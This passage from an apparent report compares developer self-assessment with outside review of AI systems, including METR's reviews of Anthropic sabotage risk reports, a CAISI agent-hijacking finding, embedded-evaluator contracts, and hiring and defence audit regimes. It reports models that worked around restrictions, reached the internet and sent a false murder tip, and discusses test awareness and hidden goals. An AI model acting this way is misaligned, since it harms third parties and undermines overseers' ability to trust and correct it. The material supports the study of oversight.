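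The researchers scored each source on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data. A source scored 0 on a subject for reporting no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

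Part of this gap comes from how the two groups entered the sample. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so they included a paper on bias because it had evaluated bias. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, whether or not the report evaluated anything. The comparison shows that developers leave many subjects out of their release reports, but not that an outsider picked at random would do a better evaluation than a developer.

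Some companies now report less about their models than they used to. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models but made only vague mentions for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers evidently knew how to report them.

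Interviews with ten people who worked for model developers suggest reasons for these gaps. One said companies run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they suggest that a lack of good tests doesn't explain every gap.

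Outsiders can't fill all the gaps either. They can test a model for biased text by using it, but the developer has to tell them how much electricity it used for training or how much it paid its data workers. Only about 8% of developers' release reports covered data workers' conditions, and outsiders added almost nothing. Similarly, a customer could test the purchasing agent with hidden notes, but only the vendor would know how many versions it had released despite a failed internal test.

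The study covers models rather than agents, and it excludes joint evaluations of subjects such as biological weapons, on which some developers work closely with outsiders. Reuel and colleagues scored whether a report gave details, not whether the evaluation was sound, so a badly designed test with a full description could score 3.

### Benchmark scores and independent reruns

Capability benchmark results are easier to compare because a developer and an outsider can run the same tasks and each publish a score. The outsider's score can be lower for honest reasons, although readers often suspect cheating.

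Published results depend partly on what is counted. A developer could truthfully publish the share of tasks its agent solved at least once in ten tries, while an independent tester could publish the share it solved every time, which is often much lower. A company buying an agent to handle purchasing should care more about the second figure, because the agent will normally process each invoice only once.

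Published scores also depend on how the test was set up. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have allowed more computing time, used better supporting software or tested a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the version behind the December score. These differences don't mean that OpenAI invented a result, but a customer who relied on the announcement would have expected too much of the product. This case concerned a model answering questions, and an agent has more settings that can differ, including its tools, memory, time limit and number of retries.

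Selective reporting can create a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's even if every run is genuine. Suppose an agent's scores are normally distributed from run to run, with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer runs the benchmark five times and publishes only the best result, the published score will on average be about 3.5 points above the agent's mean. An outsider who runs the same agent once with the same settings will usually get a lower score.

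Rerunning the agent with the developer's exact settings can help explain a gap between the developer's published score and an outsider's. If the gap disappears, the difference in set-up explains it. If it remains over many runs, the developer probably published a lucky or selected result, or left out a setting that mattered. Even if developers' scores tend to be higher, that is not conclusive evidence of selection, because developers know best how to configure their own agents and outsiders may do it badly.

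These checks need information that developers often leave out. Brundage and colleagues say that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation or show whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A developer could fill most of these gaps by publishing the model version, the settings, the number of runs and every score.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

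New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a rare case of a law that requires companies to publish results from an outside audit of an AI system. It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants.

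The main measure is the impact ratio. If a screening tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched as if they were applying for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

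Those numbers could reflect widespread noncompliance, but the law makes it impossible to tell. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test.

Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants. One bases its decision 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and work sample 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, provided the second never uses the score to overrule the interview and work sample. Applicants and researchers can't see these weights.

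Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit. Researchers can count the employers that complied but can't calculate what share of covered employers did. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody outside those companies could check which.

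The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

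Employers had a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win much more in a discrimination case. The incentives, the auditors' accounts and the published ratios are all consistent with employers suppressing bad results, but they do not prove it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which yielded 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure violations.

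Gerchick and colleagues also show that the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data are taken into account. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a tool, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and five of them pass. If all 50 are women, the women's true selection rate is 50 out of 150, and the ratio falls to about 0.67. An independent auditor can therefore calculate every ratio correctly from the available data without establishing whether a tool selects men and women at similar rates.

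The city did little to correct these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

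The comptroller did not establish that all 17 were violations, but a gap that wide suggests the agency's reviews were superficial. Both sides worked from the same published documents, so the comptroller's staff seem to have found more because they checked more carefully.

The agency also relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of test calls by the comptroller's staff to the city's hotline never reached the agency. A low number of complaints was therefore not evidence that employers obeyed the law. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

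The count of published audits under Local Law 144 shows that a legal duty to hire an outside auditor produces little public information when companies decide whether the duty applies to them. The count can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody knows how biased the unaudited tools were or how many employers dropped a bad tool because of an audit.

A law on AI agents could easily repeat the mistake, for example by requiring an audit only if an agent "substantially" controls payments. The vendor of the purchasing agent could then say that a clerk makes the final decision, even if the clerk approves every payment within seconds. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would make them much easier to find. It would be even more useful if companies that consider themselves exempt also had to file their reasons there, so that a regulator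 could check some of them.

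## When insiders and outsiders examined the same AI systems

A buyer who reads a developer's safety results usually can't tell what a second assessor would have found in the same system. In a few cases, though, outsiders have examined an AI system that the developer's own staff had already assessed, and some of both sides' findings are public. These cases are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the assessment routes, but none was an experiment, and most concern catastrophic risk from frontier models rather than failures such as a purchasing agent paying false invoices.

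### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed how likely their own company's model, Claude Opus 4, was to commit sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as tampering with AI safety research, that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

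Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report, reviewed this conclusion, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had no financial relationship with Anthropic. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account by one of the report's authors, the internal team had all the information the authors had, checked their facts and re-analysed many of their results.

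METR saw less than the internal team but much more than the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and other internal evidence among the materials METR saw. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal dangerous abilities. It then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review. METR had to take some of Anthropic's figures on trust, including estimates of the computing power used for successive models.

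The review lasted almost ten weeks, from 20 August to late October, far longer than the days or few weeks that Brundage and colleagues described as normal for outside evaluators.

Both reviewers agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but doubted some of the arguments for it. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of harmful reasoning by instinct without Anthropic's evaluations making this obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. It also thought Anthropic was too confident in ruling out that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

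The most useful finding came from a follow-up question about how the model was trained. Anthropic's case relied partly on the reasoning the model writes down before it acts, which is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing anything that looks harmful. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it and found that the amount was possibly not negligible. In the published report, Anthropic (2025) admits to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and says that working with METR helped speed up changes in its practices.

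Anthropic's own reviewers could have asked the same question, and they had better access. METR probably had the advantage of not sharing the company's assumptions, so it asked for written confirmation of something insiders took for granted. But METR could not have found the answer alone, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records and Anthropic's staff had to look for it. METR might never have known about the problem if the staff had wanted to hide it.

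We can't treat the two reviews as independent confirmations. METR received the draft internal review soon after starting its own, so it could have repeated the internal team's points or overlooked the same problems. Both groups were also criticising a case that the developer had written, and could easily have missed a risk that the case left out.

A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to read METR's review before publication. METR reports that Anthropic made no changes, and that both sides understood the purpose of this right was to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, but it could comment on what Anthropic had removed from the public report. It judged these redactions reasonable, which gives readers some assurance about text they can't see.

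Much of the reviewers' influence doesn't show in the final documents. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the problems in the published version were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of its original 23 objections. A reader who saw only the final report would overestimate the quality of Anthropic's unaided self-assessment.

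Very little depended on the outcome, because Opus 4 was already in public use and was not capable enough for Anthropic's own policy to require such a report. Reviewers and developers may find it much harder to agree when a bad review would delay a product.

### Stronger disagreements in 2026

METR had less time for its next review. Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft two weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

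METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the evidence. It thought the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the results of Anthropic's assessment, and it marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had followed up with those whose first answers were worrying, and METR feared that this might have pressured them to change their minds.

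METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that did not exist before the release. A reviewer who had to approve the model in advance would have had less evidence, which is a good reason not to use this review as a template for pre-release certification.

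Each side knew things the other did not. METR used its own tests and work by other outside researchers to identify some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, so the model was probably less capable on that test than the report stated. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments. Without METR's review, the public would not have heard about the problem.

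This time METR published reviews of both the original report and the revised version. Anthropic's revisions had resolved two significant and six minor objections. Publishing both reviews lets readers judge the self-assessment as the developer first wrote it, and other assessors could easily do the same.

Anthropic had a general right to veto the review, which made the terms of publication worse than they looked. It didn't use the veto, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about training. METR was also free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

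The clearest disagreement so far came in May, when METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic report, on the danger of models automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a company would not want this said about its safety case. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One case can't prove that assessors can safely criticize companies, but it counts against the view that an assessor who relies on a company's goodwill will always endorse its work.

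Insiders have also disclosed failures that outside reviewers had not been asked to look for. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for one kind of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report also revealed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, on misalignment and automated research, but neither was about biological weapons. A buyer who hears that "METR reviewed the report" may not realise that the review gives little assurance about the other sections.

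METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information, but it stated that it knew of no redacted information that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report said so. Using the same assessor at several companies makes their results easier to compare, though all four had agreed to take part.

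### Government testers and a rival company

In July 2025 the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its experts could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take over whatever the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

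Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

CAISI's experts at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws they had found useless to an attacker. They later learned that an attacker could get round those protections by combining ordinary software flaws with the hijacking of the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only software security or only agent hijacking, or that had run out of time, might have reported no serious problem.

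In this case, outsiders found a flaw that a capable developer's staff had missed before release. A hijacked purchasing agent could do the same kind of harm. But OpenAI has not published a comparable list of the flaws its own testers caught, so nobody outside the company can tell which group found more. OpenAI also wrote this account, and a company is more likely to publicise flaws that it fixed quickly.

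CAISI does not rely on fees from OpenAI, so it is more independent than a hired firm. But the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of control requires enforceable access, which CAISI lacked because OpenAI took part voluntarily.

A competitor can be an outside assessor. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could complete the tests. Anthropic left out o3-pro, one of OpenAI's main reasoning models, because the model did not work well with Anthropic's testing tools. Rivals have the skills and equipment to test frontier models, and little commercial reason to overstate each other's safety. However, two companies that assess each other might both be lenient, and customers couldn't expect a vendor's competitor to test every new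 purchasing agent.

### Anthropic's account of unintended actions

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are a useful test of self-assessment, because the company investigated its own models' misconduct and published what it found.

The first disclosure concerned tests of hacking skills. Anthropic began reviewing records of these tests on 23 July and stopped all the tests the same day, after finding signs that models had reached the real internet. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first account named three models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* put the number at four after Anthropic had scanned 481 million records. An outside partner had built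 the tests, so outside help doesn't guarantee that a test is safe to run.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, in which models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic said that in most incidents the model could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and began changing its training.

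The best-known incident was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form stating that it might have information about a case. According to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

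Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police learned about this on 7 October. They called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. By the published dates, the full gap was 81 days. The US Federal Trade Commission said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. If that includes the false tip, most of the delay was a failure of detection, since Anthropic took around ten weeks to notice the tip and another one or two weeks to tell the police. The delay in telling the police is harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have called them the day it discovered the tip.

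The way Anthropic searched may explain why the false tip took so long to detect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic scanned recent tests of unreleased models for escapes and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard test environment to reach outside systems it was not supposed to. That scan would probably have missed the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 had already been released and had only filled in a form on a public website. An honest self-assessment can give false reassurance if the assessors look for only one kind of failure.

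However, an outsider probably could not have done better without Anthropic's records. The police had the tip in their files, marked as spam, but could not have known that an AI model had sent it. Only someone who could read the model's logs could connect the tip to the model. The disclosure was also embarrassing, so Anthropic evidently did not publish only good news.

Outsiders can't judge whether the list is complete. Anthropic told the agencies involved and the White House, but did not name most of the agencies publicly. Readers have to trust that the company searched in the right places and reported everything important it found. An outside assessor with access to the same logs could test this, for example by checking a random sample of records for unreported incidents.

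### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Days after this disclosure, on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR researchers in the company. They have office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

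METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic gave up the veto it had held in February and can now require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. An Anthropic system described as "independently evaluated" may therefore have been reviewed under any of these three arrangements.

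OpenAI had already tried a short version of embedding. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and they could not take their computers out of the building. They found problems that OpenAI later said it had fixed in its live safeguards, although the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a summary was made public, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic had found nothing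 that severely undermined the main claims about Opus 4.6, and that full report also stayed private (METR, 2026).

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Three of the organisations, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

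OpenAI's general terms let the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details vary a lot. The table draws mainly on the terms quoted in the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Infobae for Anthropic.

| Assessor and host | Task, team and time | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams; open contact with staff, with three excluded subjects | No veto; redactions only in predefined categories, which METR may criticise |
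| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
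| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

METR's two engagements make the best comparison because the assessor is the same. At Anthropic, METR can investigate incidents and safety practices across the company. At OpenAI, it sets its own priorities but only within a single training run, a scope OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. If METR publishes a harsher report on Anthropic next year, that could simply be because Anthropic let it see more.

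Goodfire's work is closer to technical consulting than to an audit, because its main audience is the team it assesses. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer would learn more from Apollo's two reports, which must include their methods, limits and unanswered questions.

### Whether deep access makes findings better

An assessor inside the company can follow up an unexpected result the same day, ask who made a decision, and check what staff say against the records. OpenAI argues that access to code, data and researchers helps assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". The 2025 sabotage review supports this, because METR found the error about training by questioning the company and could not have found it by using the public product. Talking to employees seems particularly valuable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said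 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

Access is less useful to outside investigators who lack time and staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three later described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

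The same limit could affect METR at Anthropic. The company compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks get whole teams that rotate and follow established procedures. His objection is fair if anyone reads METR's reports as an assessment of the whole company. Six people can still investigate a few important questions thoroughly, provided they choose the questions themselves.

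The comparison with banks is also weak because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need developers' money. But it needs access, which only developers can provide, and this gives it a reason to be tactful. Assessors who work beside a developer's staff for months may also adopt the staff's views, as the volunteers in Moore and colleagues' experiments did with their clients.

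The host can also affect the findings more directly. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Von Arx, none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This last rule usefully stops assessors from publishing gossip, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to something. But an employee who knows about a serious problem would have to raise it in front of OpenAI.

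According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The three researchers consider the new arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise and say it lets OpenAI hide things easily.

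OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Its caution is understandable, because an assessor who moves between laboratories could carry secrets to a competitor. But Anthropic faces the same risk and imposes fewer restrictions on assessors, so OpenAI's tightest rules are probably stricter than security requires.

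These cases suggest that deep access improves assessors' findings and that control by the host limits them. A developer could give wide access without that control by letting assessors choose the questions, talk to staff in private and report every redaction. Anthropic's terms of October 2026 come closer to this than any of OpenAI's, but METR has yet to show what it can find under Anthropic's terms. A contract that gives the host no veto means little until an assessor publishes something the host would have preferred to keep quiet.

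### Developers chose most of these engagements

Developers invited nearly all of these assessors, and usually set or agreed to the system, timing and subject of the assessment. A company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, which leaves no case to study. Those that do take part are probably more careful than average. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often outsiders agree with self-assessments across the industry, though the rate is probably lower than in these cases.

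METR also appears in most of them. It has unusual expertise, a good reputation and no need for fees, so its record is weak evidence of how an ordinary audit firm would perform if a small vendor hired it to check a purchasing agent.

Insiders and outsiders can each find problems that the other misses, and this is true however the developers picked the cases. METR's questions exposed a mistake that people inside Anthropic had missed, and CAISI found flaws that OpenAI's testers had missed. Anthropic's staff traced a false police tip that nobody outside had recognised. How often one group catches what the other misses is still unknown.

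Researchers could estimate this if insiders and outsiders examined the same agent separately and filed their findings before seeing each other's. If insiders found *I* faults, outsiders found *O* and both groups found *B* of the same ones, a rough estimate of the total would be:

*I* × *O* / *B*

Suppose insiders find 12 faults in the purchasing agent, outsiders find 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 8 / 4 = 24. Together the two groups have found 16 different faults, so about 8 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

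The formula assumes that each group is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other has found it. If some faults are hard for both groups to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The sabotage reviews would not have worked for this estimate, because METR read the internal team's draft before finishing its own. Keeping the two lists apart until both were complete would have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose which agents to examine, to address the selection problem.

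## What each route costs

A company that has its AI purchasing agent assessed pays for preparation, staff time, secure access, delay and retesting as well as the assessor's fee, which is often not the largest cost. Self-assessment avoids some of these costs but makes others harder to see.

### What self-assessment avoids and what it hides

A company that checks its own agent pays no outside assessor, although it may still hire consultants. It avoids most of the cost of secure access, because its engineers already have accounts and it doesn't need to prepare a protected copy of the logs for an outsider. It also doesn't have to wait for an assessor to become available.

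Self-assessment still takes preparation and staff time, but these costs are harder to see. An engineer who spends three weeks testing the agent with hidden notes draws the same salary as in any other three weeks, so the work may never appear in a budget as an assessment cost. The company also has to collect records and fix weaknesses, whoever does the checking. If it skips this work because no outsider is coming, self-assessment looks cheap, but the customer bears the risk. An internal team can retest the agent cheaply after each model change, but it can also quietly skip the retest.

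A wrong self-assessment can lead to legal costs years later. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the allegations included inaccurate assessments, and that the government did not identify a particular cyberattack or data breach. The settlement does not prove the allegations, and the $13 million also covered allegations of missing security controls.

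The cost of an independent internal team is mostly fixed. Suppose two reviewers cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure) and review every change to an agent. A vendor with five agents that each change monthly would get 60 reviews a year, at about $6,700 each. A start-up with one agent that changes quarterly would pay $100,000 per review, and might do better to hire an outside firm.

### CMMC and the cost of changing the assessor

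The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is an American programme for checking that defence contractors protect sensitive government information. At its Level 2, every contractor must meet the same 110 security requirements, but some contracts accept a self-assessment and others demand certification by an outside firm. CMMC therefore shows how changing the assessor affects cost when the standard stays the same.

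The estimates in the table come from the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the federal rule that set up the programme. Each assessment is valid for three years. Totals may differ from the sums by a dollar because of rounding.

| Cost | Small firm, self-assessed | Small firm, certified | Larger firm, self-assessed | Larger firm, certified |
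|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $14,426 | $20,699 | $18,015 | $26,264 |
| The firm's own work during the assessment | $15,542 | $45,509 | $19,964 | $28,600 |
| Reporting and confirming the result | $4,310 | $4,310 | $5,424 | $5,424 |
| Assessor's fee | $0 | $31,234 | $0 | $52,056 |
| Total | $34,277 | $101,752 | $43,403 | $112,345 |

Certification costs a small firm about $67,500 more than self-assessment, and the assessor's fee accounts for less than half of the difference. Most of the rest pays for people to answer the assessor's questions and produce evidence. The Department of Defense assumed that a small firm would use an outside IT provider for much of this work, and estimated that a certified firm would pay that provider about $45,800, more than it pays the assessor. Even a firm that assesses itself would pay the provider about $22,900, or two-thirds of its total cost. A vendor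 that budgets only for an auditor's quoted fee could therefore badly underestimate the cost of certification.

The Department of Defense forecast these figures from assumed hours and hourly rates. It assumed that every firm would pass on the first attempt, and it left the market to set the actual price of certification. It also excluded the cost of the security controls, because contractors should have had them in place since the end of 2017.

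Estimates that include the controls are much higher. The federal Small Business Administration put the total at up to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment (SBA (2026)). Its news release doesn't show the calculation, and the agency was arguing against the certification requirement. But if its figures are roughly right, the self-assessment route would still cost about two-thirds as much as the outside route. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* points out that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

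The gap between SBA's two figures is about $205,000, three times the gap in the federal rule. Outside firms may charge more than the Department of Defense expected. Companies may also do more security work when they know an outsider will check it, in which case part of the saving from self-assessment comes from doing less security work.

Actual quotes vary too. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

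Self-assessment was cheaper but had a poor record. CSIS reports that in 2022, when contractors mostly reported their own compliance, the department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. Ten contractors can't represent an industry of many thousands, and there were no CMMC-certified firms to compare them with, but the result explains why the department wanted outside checks.

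The Pentagon has now suspended most outside assessments. On 13 July 2026 it halted the phase that would have made certification widespread from November, and in September it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts while keeping the security requirements. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance "doesn't equal security" and amounts to a check at one point in time (MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). That objection applies equally to the self-assessments that remain.

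### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditor's attestation

American financial law offers a comparison based on fees companies have paid. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires every public company's management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor test those controls and give an opinion, called an attestation. Most companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from attestation, as are some with low revenue and many that have recently gone public.

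*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from attestation between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and rose another $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies subject to attestation had 19% higher audit fees than exempt ones.

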